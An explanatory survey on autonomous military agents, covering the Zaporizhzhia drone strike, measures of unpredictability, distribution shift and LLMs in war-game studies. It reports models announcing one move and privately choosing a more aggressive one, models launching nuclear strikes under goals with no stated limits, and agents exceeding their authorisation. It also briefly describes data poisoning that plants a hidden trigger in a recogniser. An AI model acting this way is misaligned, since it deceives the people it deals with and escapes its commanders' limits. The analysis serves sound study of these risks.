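# Unpredictability, responsibility and bias in autonomous military agents

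## Autonomous military agents and the three challenges

An autonomous military agent is an AI system that perceives a military situation and selects actions in it without a human choosing each one. An early example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships from incoming missiles, which entered service with the United States Navy in 1980. During an engagement it searches, tracks, fires and checks the result with no input from the crew. More than twenty other states have since adopted it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observes that such weapons have so far been used mostly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians, and expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and places. Three worries recur in the debate about these agents: that an agent will do something nobody expected, that nobody will be held responsible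 for what it did, and that it will treat some people unjustifiably worse than others.

### Weapons, decision support and LLM agents

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) use similar definitions, as does the June 2026 draft text of the UN expert group that discusses these weapons in Geneva, which refers to systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target". A fielded example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Its operators choose the area and launch it. The Harpy then searches for radar emissions, compares each one with a stored library of hostile signatures, and attacks a match without human approval.

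Here, "select" can mean choosing a category of target or finding a particular target within that category. Harpy's operators have already decided to destroy enemy radars, and the weapon finds a particular one. Sari argues that target selection is therefore never wholly automatic, even in a truly autonomous weapon, because people choose the category. Much of the disagreement about real incidents arises because writers use "select" in different senses.

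A decision-support system recommends targets or courses of action to a human. It is an agent in a looser sense, since its only actions are its recommendations, and at least one human decision comes between these and any use of force. Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel") reportedly cross-references phone data, imagery and location records to propose targets, for instance by checking that a flagged phone number is located at a particular address.

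An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to tools and memory so that it can plan and carry out steps towards a goal stated in plain language. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced Thunderforge, a project to bring such agents into campaign planning at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. These agents can surprise their users, partly because goals stated in plain language leave many details unspecified.

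These forms overlap, since a language model can be part of a decision-support system. In a joint statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, Amnesty International and Access Now object to using language models in such systems to generate and rank targets.

### In, on and off the loop

Military writers describe the human's role using a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack, and attacking. With a human in the loop, the system may detect, recognise and track an object, but an operator must approve the attack. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while an operator watches and can step in. With a human off the loop (many writers say "out of the loop"), no person takes part in the attack after launch, as with Harpy.

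The labels describe who has formal authority over a decision, but that person may contribute little of the judgment behind it. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, takes up a point from researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that an operator in the loop still chooses, often under time pressure, from a list the system has drawn up. At the extreme, the operator presses "confirm" without judging anything, and a decision-support system works much like an autonomous weapon.

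### Behaviour learned from data

People compiled Harpy's library and can inspect it, but a system built by machine learning has no such list. Its engineers gather thousands of images, and people label each one according to whether it contains, for example, a fuel tank. A neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, turns each image into a score. A training program compares the score with the label, shifts the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the errors are few. The engineers then set a threshold, and the finished system treats anything that scores above it as a fuel tank. Nobody wrote down what a fuel tank looks like, so the system's target profile, the sensed features that it treats as marking a target, is whatever pattern the training left in those values. That pattern may differ from what the engineers had in mind.

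How often such a recogniser's marks are wrong depends on both its false positive rate and the base rate. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly marks as targets, and the base rate is the share of a population that belongs to the category sought. Suppose a recogniser catches 90 per cent of military vehicles and has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Among 1,000 vehicles on a front-line road, half of them military, it marks 450 military vehicles and 25 civilian ones, so about 95 per cent of its marks are right. In a city where only 20 vehicles in 1,000 are military, the same software marks 18 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones, so nearly three in four of its marks are wrong.

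Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that, with enough cheap drones, even a 25 per cent error rate ceases to matter to the side that launches them. Those errors still endanger people near objects that are targeted by mistake.

### Three duties under the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, places three duties on attackers that bear on all of this.

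Under the principle of distinction, attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A fuel tank, for example, counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what was foreseeable at the time, so the actual death toll does not by itself prove or rule out a breach.

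Precautions in attack are the practical steps that make the other two duties workable. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, choose means and methods that keep incidental harm low, and call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Above all, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

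Lawyers disagree about when that last check has to happen if a machine finds the target. The ICRC's position suggests that operators must complete it before launch. Sari replies that the duty applies to the actual person or object attacked, which nobody knows at launch, so part of the duty remains unfulfilled while the weapon is in flight. The same problem affects proportionality, because nobody can weigh harm against advantage before knowing what the target is.

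### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On the morning of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Шподарева (2026) reported that evening, in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, that two people had died and nine had been injured, including an eight-year-old boy among the injured. The death toll later reached three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Officials that day described an ordinary drone strike and did not mention AI.

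An investigation by *The New York Times* revealed that part of the story seven weeks later, on 24 August. *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary by the Russian exile news outlet Meduza, sets out the evidence from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was a Molniya, a small, cheap winged aircraft, and it flew in a group of about six. The Molniyas that the investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals. Inside such drones the investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computing module that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Its unencrypted memory held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that, according to the experts, showed what kinds of object the makers had trained the drone to recognise and attack.

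The investigators inferred from this that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, here the petrol station, and that the software picks the final target on the approach, here propane tanks. The drone did not reach the tanks on 6 July. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded close by. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency report, it crashed into a wall.

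Some findings are better supported than others. The absence of a radio link is the best supported, because both the missing antennas and the radio silence indicate it. It also fits an earlier report from 1 July, when InternetUA's *"Це поганий знак": "Флеш" виявив нову модифікацію російського дрона "Молнія"* (2026) carried a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, about a Molniya that had attacked with only a camera and a computer on board. The identification of the hardware is also fairly well supported, since Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. But those photographs show modules from two other drones, and the *Times* did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. The public evidence about that drone is the word of Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war. Russia has not acknowledged the strike.

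The evidence is weakest on what the software did in the last seconds. The missing antenna proves that nobody was steering the drone, but not that a recogniser was selecting a target. The code is better evidence, but it shows only what the makers built the drone to do. The published findings do not settle whether the software had already picked out a tank when the drone hit the building, or whether the fault lay in recognition, navigation or basic flying. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes this as a general problem with drones that fly without a data link, which may leave no operator logs or video to examine afterwards. Meduza and The Insider do not report any military use of the station, so it is also unclear whether the intended target was lawful.

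Accounts also differ on whether the AI "chose" its target. ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* gives the AI the largest role, attributing the decision to strike the petrol station to the minicomputer and not to a human. This conflicts with fuller accounts, in which operators picked the station. According to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), people chose the area and the AI chose the specific object. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, attributes more of the choice to the humans, who programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks and so selected "a target category, not a victim". Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts consider these the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

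Distinguishing the kind of target from the individual target resolves most of this conflict. People chose the station and, through the training, the kind of object to look for. The software's task was to find an individual tank. No person or program selected the three people who died.

The drone's legal classification is harder to settle. Under the UN group's June 2026 draft, a system is not a lethal autonomous weapon if the attackers themselves determine "the specific target or group of targets". The Zaporizhzhia drone was therefore not an autonomous weapon under that draft if the tanks at one known petrol station count as such a group. If the operators fixed only a place and a type of object, the drone falls in the same category as Harpy. The second reading fits the reported code better, though the drone's search area, a single forecourt, was far smaller than Harpy's.

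### The swarm near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have used autonomous weapons against people in mid-2024. In June 2026 *New Scientist* reported remarks by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, about a one-off test. Ten quadcopters with no data link or video flew themselves to the front near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. They used an onboard model to search a set zone and attacked whatever targets it identified, killing at least two Russian soldiers.

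Kokhanovskyy is the only source for the account. Sari, in *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok*, advises caution, finding it odd that anyone would test a weapon without collecting data on its performance. Even if the account is true, the case differs legally from Zaporizhzhia. Much of the front line in the account is practically empty of civilians, and if the operators had made sure that the zone was, they had met much of the requirement of distinction before launch. But the law also protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and the drones would have had to recognise them unaided.

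### Three questions

The Zaporizhzhia strike is the better documented of the two cases, and each of the three challenges raises a question about it.

Could the people who launched the drone have foreseen that it would hit a building and explode among civilians? How much should they have had to know about its behaviour before sending it into a city?

Who is answerable for the deaths of Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii, when the operators chose a petrol station, engineers trained the recogniser, commanders approved an experimental weapon, and none of them chose to kill these three? (Criminal liability is only one part of that.)

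Did the recogniser's training images, or the decision to make propane tanks its target, put some people in more danger than others without justification?

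## What it means for an agent to be unpredictable

Whether an agent is unpredictable depends on who is making the prediction, what they know, and how detailed the prediction has to be. Many disagreements about unpredictability come from leaving one of these factors out. Before the crash in Zaporizhzhia, an engineer who had watched earlier test flights could perhaps have predicted that some of the six drones would hit something on the way in, but nobody could have predicted which drone would hit which wall, or at what minute. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), a press release from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, refers to "significant ambiguity" about what it means for a system to be predictable.

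How predictable an agent is depends on who is predicting, because people differ in skill and familiarity. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, gives the example of a dog whose owner can easily predict its behaviour while a stranger cannot. An engineer can likewise give precise answers about a complex weapon where a layperson can only guess. But even the engineer may lack the right information if the machine learns. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame Part 5* points out that predicting what a learning machine will do requires knowing what it has learned, and it may have learned some of that from experience after its designers handed it over.

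Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, observe that all autonomous systems fail at some point, so their users can expect harm in general without knowing when or how it will happen. They conclude that predictability varies with the user and the surroundings, so engineers cannot measure it once and for all.

### A measure of unpredictability

Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, turn this relation into a number. Let *x* describe a single use of a system: the task, the system itself and the person using it. Let *v* be the result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A predictor *f* looks at *x*, or at part of it, and gives a probability of success before the system runs. The error is the squared gap between the forecast and the result. If *F* is the set of predictors that someone can build on a given budget of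 data, time and computing power, the unpredictability *Q* is the average error of the best one:

*Q* = minimum, over all *f* in *F*, of the average of (*f*(*x*) − *v*)²

The average runs over the uses that the system will actually meet, so moving to a new battlefield can change *Q* even if the software stays the same. (The paper allows other ways of scoring, provided that honest probabilities score best.)

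Suppose a drone's recogniser is always right over open country, where the drone makes 70 per cent of its flights, and always wrong over towns. A predictor who doesn't know the destination does best by forecasting 0.7 every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A predictor who knows the destination forecasts 1 or 0 and is never wrong, so *Q* falls to zero. Suppose a second drone has a fault that occurs purely at random on 30 per cent of flights. Its *Q* is also 0.21, and no further knowledge can reduce it. An earlier version of the paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives the same figure for a biased coin. Both drones have the same success rate, but operators can avoid the first drone's failures by not sending it over towns, while they can't avoid the second's by choosing where to send it.

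Zhou and colleagues report that more information reduced prediction error in a real competition, where AI agents looked for rewards in simulated arenas. A predictor that used only the overall success rate had an error of 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate cut the error to 0.176, and a model that also used three facts about the task, such as the size of the reward and the distance to it, cut it to 0.154.

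People can do much worse than the best available predictor. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, which the same paper describes, ordinary people forecast whether an AI would succeed. Their average error was about 0.25, compared with 0.15 for a well-calibrated predictor and 0.25 for someone who always answered "50 per cent". The participants judged the AI as they would a person, so they distrusted it after one mistake on a question they found easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. A laboratory may therefore report a low *Q* for a weapon even though *Q* is much higher for operators who rely only on their intuition.

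A system that always fails has a *Q* of zero, so predictability alone is no recommendation.

### Predicting success and predicting actions

*Q* concerns whether things will go well, which is narrower than what the agent will do. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability by how well people can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" Their definition covers correct outputs as well as errors. They warn that even a system with no faults may produce formally correct but unwanted results that nobody could have foreseen at deployment. For example, an LLM agent told to find the fastest route for a supply convoy might follow its instructions exactly and choose a road full of refugees.

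Zhou and colleagues defend the narrower target. A passenger in a self-driving car needs to know whether it will arrive safely, but doesn't need a forecast of every turn of the wheel, which would depend on what other drivers do. This approach works well when everyone agrees on what a good journey is. In war, somebody has to decide beforehand which results count as failures, and the forecast will omit any harm that nobody listed. The broader question that Taddeo and colleagues ask would cover such harms, but it is much harder to answer.

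The ethicist Wendell Wallach gave an older definition at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons: a weapon is predictable if its anticipated behaviour occurs within the limits of its task and yields the intended result. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (Wallach, 2016) rightly treats this as a matter of degree. But by requiring the intended result, the definition wrongly implies that a weapon is unpredictable if it misses in a way everyone foresaw.

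*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), the UNIDIR study behind the press release, distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is the degree to which a system performs in use as it did in testing or training. Operational predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate what it will do in a particular use. Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for radars, could score high on technical predictability but low on operational predictability. It may match signals to its library exactly as it did on the test range, but the crew that launches it cannot predict which radar it will strike, or when, because that depends on which radars the enemy switches on. More testing would not remove this uncertainty. Some operational unpredictability comes with autonomy itself, since one reason to use an autonomous weapon is to deal with situations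 its users cannot foresee.

### Unreliability, opacity and randomness

Harpy also shows that an agent can be unpredictable without being unreliable, opaque or random. It can hit hostile radars every time, its library is open to inspection, and it does not choose targets at random. An agent can likewise be only unreliable, only opaque or only random.

An agent is unreliable if it fails too often at its task. Wood describes anti-radiation missiles, which generally lock on to the strongest radio source in view and cannot tell military transmitters from civilian ones. In an area with both, such a missile is an unreliable way to hit only military targets, but anyone who knows its simple rule and the positions of the transmitters can predict what it will hit. Wood would call the missile reliable because it follows its rule, and he blames the negligent user for what he calls "predictable misbehavior".

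An agent is opaque when people cannot see how it arrives at its actions. Wood's example is the combat assault dog, whose handler cannot see what goes on in its brain but may still rely on the dog. The campaign group Article 36 takes the opposing view that users lose predictability when they don't understand a system well enough. Both views can be right, in different conditions. A long record of good behaviour supports predictions while conditions resemble those in which the dog or machine built it up. If conditions change, a handler who doesn't understand what drove the behaviour has little way of knowing whether the record still applies.

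Randomness always leaves some unpredictability at the finest level of detail, as with the drone whose fault occurred by chance, but it may leave almost none at a coarser level. Even when a gun works properly, its shells scatter around the aim point because of small variations in propellant and wind, and gunners cannot predict where the next one will land. But the mechanism is well understood and gunners know how wide the scatter is, so they can predict quite accurately how a hundred shells will spread over a field.

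### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with each other. Daniel Trusilo, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, argues that individual drones may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable. His example is the Hunter 2-S, a swarming drone made by Halcon. What each drone does will depend on the others and on the enemy, so nobody can predict its actions, but this also makes the swarm harder to stop. Trusilo says that critics who object to the unpredictability of individual drones and supporters who praise the reliability of the swarm can both be correct.

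The definition covers this case because it already includes a level of detail, but Trusilo's claim depends on whether the drones fail independently. Suppose 100 drones fly towards an airfield and each has a 70 per cent chance of arriving, independently of the others. The best forecast for any one drone still has an error of 0.21. The total is far easier to predict, because between 61 and 79 drones will arrive in about 19 swarms out of 20. Suppose instead that all 100 share a software fault that brings down every one of them on 30 per cent of missions. Each drone's chance of arriving is still 70 per cent, but either all of them arrive or none do, so the swarm is as hard to predict as a single drone.

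Real swarms fall somewhere between these cases. Coordination makes the total steadier if one drone takes over the target of a lost neighbour. But Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions within a swarm can create feedback loops and unintended risks. These could make the total less steady than it would be if the drones acted independently. Trusilo gives no trial results, so the makers of a particular swarm would have to test it as a whole to establish whether its overall behaviour is predictable.

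Predictability also depends on which outcome people care about. A commander who wants to close the airfield can plan on 61 to 79 arrivals, but people who live along the route care where the other 21 to 39 will come down. The duty of distinction applies to each thing attacked, so a good forecast of the total does not fulfil it.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, each trying to surround more territory. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won four. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line, in a way human experts had learned to avoid. One commentator called it a "totally unthinkable move". Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, thought at first that it was a bad move. AlphaGo estimated that a human would have played it one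 time in 10,000. Later commentators credited it with winning the game.

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson calls this property "unpredictable brilliance". The move was brilliant because it proved decisive, and unpredictable because a human would almost certainly not have chosen it and because the experts watching could not see what it would achieve, even after it was played.

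The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an estimate of how likely a human was to play the move, not how likely AlphaGo was to play it. A predictor with a copy of the program, the same position and the same computing time would probably have predicted the move correctly. The commentators relied on their knowledge of human play, which was a poor guide to how AlphaGo would play.

Simpson expects the same property in decision-support systems. They will sometimes recommend courses of action that look wasteful or dangerous, he argues, and these may be where the greatest advantage lies. Here the surprise takes a different form. The commander reads the recommendation before anyone acts on it, so the action itself is no longer unforeseen. What remains unpredictable is whether it will work, and at that moment a brilliant plan and a blunder may look the same. (What this does to the commander's share of the blame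 is a separate matter.)

There is little evidence for extending the idea to command. Simpson's other examples are poker, chess, the video game Dota 2 and simulated dogfights. Some of these involve hidden information, as war does, but in all of them the machine can practise under exact rules. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program, played itself 4.9 million times. A headquarters could rehearse a campaign that way only in a simulation, which may be wrong about the enemy.

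### Predicting a better player

Surprises like move 37 seem bound to happen whenever an agent is better than the people using it. Mind Matters (2019), an online magazine, carried an argument to this effect about superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. It can be adapted to any agent that is better than its user at some task:

1. The agent performs the task better than its user.
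2. Suppose that the user, unaided, can predict every move the agent will make, in time to act on the prediction.
3. Then the user can make those same moves.
4. Anyone who makes the same moves performs as well as the agent.
5. That contradicts the first premise, so the user cannot predict every move.

The third step fails if the agent's advantage lies in execution. In the simulated dogfights that Simpson describes, an AI beat human-controlled fighters 5–0 and strongly preferred to shoot head-on as the two aircraft closed. Human pilots avoid that shot because it risks a collision and the chance to fire lasts only a split second. A pilot could learn to expect the shot and still be unable to copy it. The word "unaided" matters too, since a user with a copy of the agent could run it to see what it would do.

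Where the agent's advantage does lie in judgment, the argument holds, but it shows only that the user cannot predict every move. The user might still predict 99 moves in 100, with the agent's whole advantage in the remaining one. The argument also does not apply to agents that are worse than their users. Nothing suggests that the Zaporizhzhia drone recognised fuel tanks better than a person would, so if its behaviour surprised anyone, there must be another explanation, perhaps how it was trained.

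The argument also does not show that outcomes are unpredictable. A weak chess player who faces a strong program cannot predict its moves but can be fairly sure of losing. Mind Matters quotes a description of this as a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Similarly, Zhou and colleagues cite tests of AI agents on long software and cybersecurity tasks, in which the time a human expert needs for a task was a good predictor of an agent's chance of completing it, although it does not show which steps the agent will take.

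Such forecasts cover only the goal that the agent is good at achieving. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a crushing one. Its skill gave spectators a reason to expect a win, but not a big one. Similarly, confidence that a planning agent will take a bridge is no reason for confidence about how many civilians will die, unless its makers made limiting civilian deaths part of the goal.

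An agent's limits are often easier to predict than its actions. AlphaGo could not play off the board, and a drone cannot fly further than its battery allows or explode with more force than its warhead can produce. These limits hold because they don't depend on the agent's judgment, whereas an instruction to avoid civilians does. If the investigators are right that operators programmed the Zaporizhzhia drone to fly to the petrol station, the operators could have known they were sending an explosive into a city without predicting what its software would do there.

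## Why learned agents behave unexpectedly in war

Many of the surprises described in the literature begin when a war stops resembling the tests that a learned agent has passed.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which an agent is trained and those in which it is used. It typically causes errors when the agent has learned to identify targets by a feature that separates the labelled training examples but has nothing to do with what makes something a target. The makers test the agent on examples from the same collection, where the feature works just as well, so the tests do not reveal the problem. When the army then uses the agent in a place where the feature is common for other reasons, the agent misidentifies targets with the same confidence as before.

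Suppose engineers train a recogniser on 1,000 trucks near a front line, 500 of them military. Tarpaulins cover the loads of 90 per cent of the military trucks and 5 per cent of the civilian ones. The rule "covered means military" marks 450 military trucks and 25 civilian ones as military, so 95 per cent of the trucks it marks are military. The army then sends the system to a farming region at harvest, where only 50 trucks in 1,000 are military and 40 per cent of the civilian trucks are covered to protect crops. The rule now marks 45 military trucks and 380 civilian ones, so only 11 per cent of the trucks it marks are military.

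Two things changed at once. The rule would have been right about 49 per cent of the time if the base rate alone had fallen, and about 69 per cent if only the farmers' habits had been different. An army can estimate the base rate from ordinary intelligence and allow for it before deployment, but it would ask about tarpaulins only if somebody knew that the recogniser depended on them. Operators who count only missed targets might not notice the problem either, because the system still catches 90 per cent of military trucks.

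*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives similar examples, such as a vision system that learned mostly from desert scenes and struggles in jungle, or a recogniser that works in clear weather and fails in fog. These are illustrations, not reports of incidents. Browne and Bailey mainly criticise the nine-level scale the Pentagon uses to rate how mature a technology is. A prototype can reach level seven by working in one operational environment and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Mechanical parts tend to fail in repeatable ways, so a single demonstration reveals more about them than about a neural network.

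### Deception by an enemy

An enemy can create a shift on purpose and choose the one that does the most damage. It first has to learn or guess which feature the recogniser relies on, perhaps by watching which vehicles the attacker hits, and then add or remove that feature. In the front-line example, if the army leaves tarpaulins on only 50 of its 500 trucks, the share that the recogniser detects falls from 90 per cent to 10 per cent. The army can also put the tarpaulins over wrecks so that the attacker wastes munitions on them.

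The enemy loses little by this trick because a truck works just as well without a tarpaulin. Features that a target needs to function are harder to fake or hide. An enemy can hide a radar from Harpy by switching it off, but then cannot use it.

Browne and Bailey also mention poisoned data, which is deception during training. An enemy slips mislabelled images into the training data, such as pictures of its own vehicles with a certain marking, labelled as civilian. The system learns from these images just as it does from the rest. It may then pass every ordinary test and fail only when a vehicle with that marking appears.

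Good test scores are a less reliable guide to how a weapon will perform against an enemy than to how it will handle ordinary distribution shift. The scores are averages over cases the testers picked, but an enemy needs to find only one kind of case in which the weapon fails, and can keep searching after it enters service.

An opponent can also mislead an agent by how it behaves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model forecast its opponent's next move, announced its own, and then privately chose a move that did not have to match the announcement. At low stakes, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Once the crisis turned nuclear, most of its moves were more aggressive than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adapt. In one game, GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatch to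 "poor self-calibration" and lost decisively. Payne regards Claude's pattern as a deliberate strategy. Even if it was not, Claude's early moves gave opponents a poor basis for predicting its later ones.

### Goals pursued literally

A commander's instruction states an aim but only a few of the limits on how to pursue it, because those limits usually go without saying. An agent looks for the action that best satisfies the instruction. The more options it can consider, the more likely it is to find one that the commander would have ruled out if anyone had thought to mention it. Browne and Bailey give the example of a loitering munition that "creatively" seeks targets outside its authorisation.

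*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine language models on a goal that lacked the obvious limits. Each model advised Alpha, a fictional state competing with Beta for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. According to the prompt, launching them would eliminate Beta and bring immediate victory without retaliation, and Alpha's leaders expected to win. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds and left the tenth to the model.

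In one version Alpha already controlled 55 per cent of the resource and Beta 10 per cent, so Alpha was going to win anyway. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in all 30 of their English-language runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

The prompt presented the task as an academic game, and under its rules a launch was the surest way to win. The models that launched every time were following their instructions, and might respond differently to a real crisis. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results are more informative, because they suggest what happens to a limit that nobody states. In 13 of its 30 runs its written reasoning included words about morality, human cost or disproportion, and it launched in only one of these. It launched in 11 of the other 17. The model's training apparently supplied the missing limit in some runs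 and not in others, so a commander could not rely on it. (Touchent drew up the list of words after reading the models' reasoning, and treats this result as exploratory.)

### Four features of LLM agents

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes four features of LLM agents that can lead to actions the commander didn't intend. The paper mainly covers agents that combine reports from many sensors into one picture of the battlefield and assign drones and other equipment to tasks.

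Initiative means the agent chooses its own next step, including when to consult a human. Older software stops and asks at a point engineers fixed in advance, such as a certain confidence level. An LLM agent might recall that tree shade had changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle, and so carry on with lower confidence or send another sensor to check. A commander who wants the agent to ask when in doubt therefore relies on the agent's own judgment of what counts as doubt.

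Interpretation is the agent's ability to work with material in no fixed format, such as radio transcripts and patrol notes. If a drone's video shows four vehicles while a patrol reports "a small convoy", the agent may treat the discrepancy as a clue instead of averaging the two. But the agent interprets its orders in the same way. Davidovic points out that even if engineers write explicit rules about when to consult a human, a language model still has to work out what those rules mean in each situation.

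A goal-directed agent breaks an order into smaller goals and reorders them as events unfold. "Maintain air superiority over sector 7" might become a list of areas to watch, contacts to identify and aircraft to intercept. A new radar contact could change the list within seconds, and the commander who approved the order may never have seen it. The agent restates part of the commander's intention in each smaller goal, so small departures from that intention can add up even if every step looks reasonable.

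Dynamic memory lets an agent use its past observations and actions to interpret new observations. For example, it may rate an area as low-threat, then raise the rating six hours later because a new radar pattern resembles one that came before an ambush. The agent can therefore respond differently to two situations that look identical to the operator, who may be unable to tell whether the agent used relevant information or made a mistake. Memory also makes the agent in the field somewhat different from the one that testers examined.

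These features lead Davidovic to doubt that human judgment still has much effect where such agents work. The examples are hypothetical. Several are modelled on the command system Lattice, and Davidovic acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Lattice has an LLM agent at its core. But the US Department of Defense's AI strategy of January 2026 does call for agents in battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

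### Different answers to the same question

Language models can also surprise their users by answering the same question differently each time. A model writes its answer in pieces of roughly a word each. At each step it gives every possible next piece a probability, and the software draws one at random. With a setting called temperature at 1, the software draws according to the model's probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely piece.

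*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in nuclear crises. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models from American and Chinese developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2 (all four since superseded by newer versions), answered every prompt five times at a temperature of 1. In the escalation scenarios, they chose among five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force.

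A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Gemini was the most consistent, with full agreement on 72 per cent, and DeepSeek the least, with 25 per cent. Some disagreements were between neighbouring options, but on 24 per cent of prompts a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time, which may explain a little of the variation, although an option's position had only a small effect in these scenarios.

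Variation like this makes testing harder. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five runs of a scenario, five test runs will miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A staff officer who asks the model only once can't tell how typical the answer is.

The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem, since a model that prefers a mixture of threats and talks has to pick one or the other. But free-form answers also varied in an earlier experiment, which Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) reported in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They asked five models, all now superseded, to advise a president in a crisis over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt in each simulation and used software to score how much each pair differed in meaning. Each model's answers differed in substance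 as well as wording, and some pairs had almost nothing in common.

Lowering the temperature removes most of the randomness, but a model can still be sensitive to wording. Shrivastava and colleagues also set the temperature to 0 and rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rephrasing could change the advice more than random sampling did.

Touchent found an even larger effect by translating the prompt. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. The language the model reasoned in seemed to matter more than the language of the prompt. When Alpha was already winning and the prompt was in English, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. The models that launched almost every time in English also did so in Japanese.

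Only the variation caused by wording and language is predictable in principle, just as only one of the two drones that failed on 30 per cent of flights was predictable. Someone who knew how a model responds to each wording and language could predict these effects, but at present users have to discover them by trial.

Jensen and colleagues did not test human experts on their scenarios, so it is unclear whether people would be more consistent. A consistent model is also not necessarily a restrained one. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

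### Escalation

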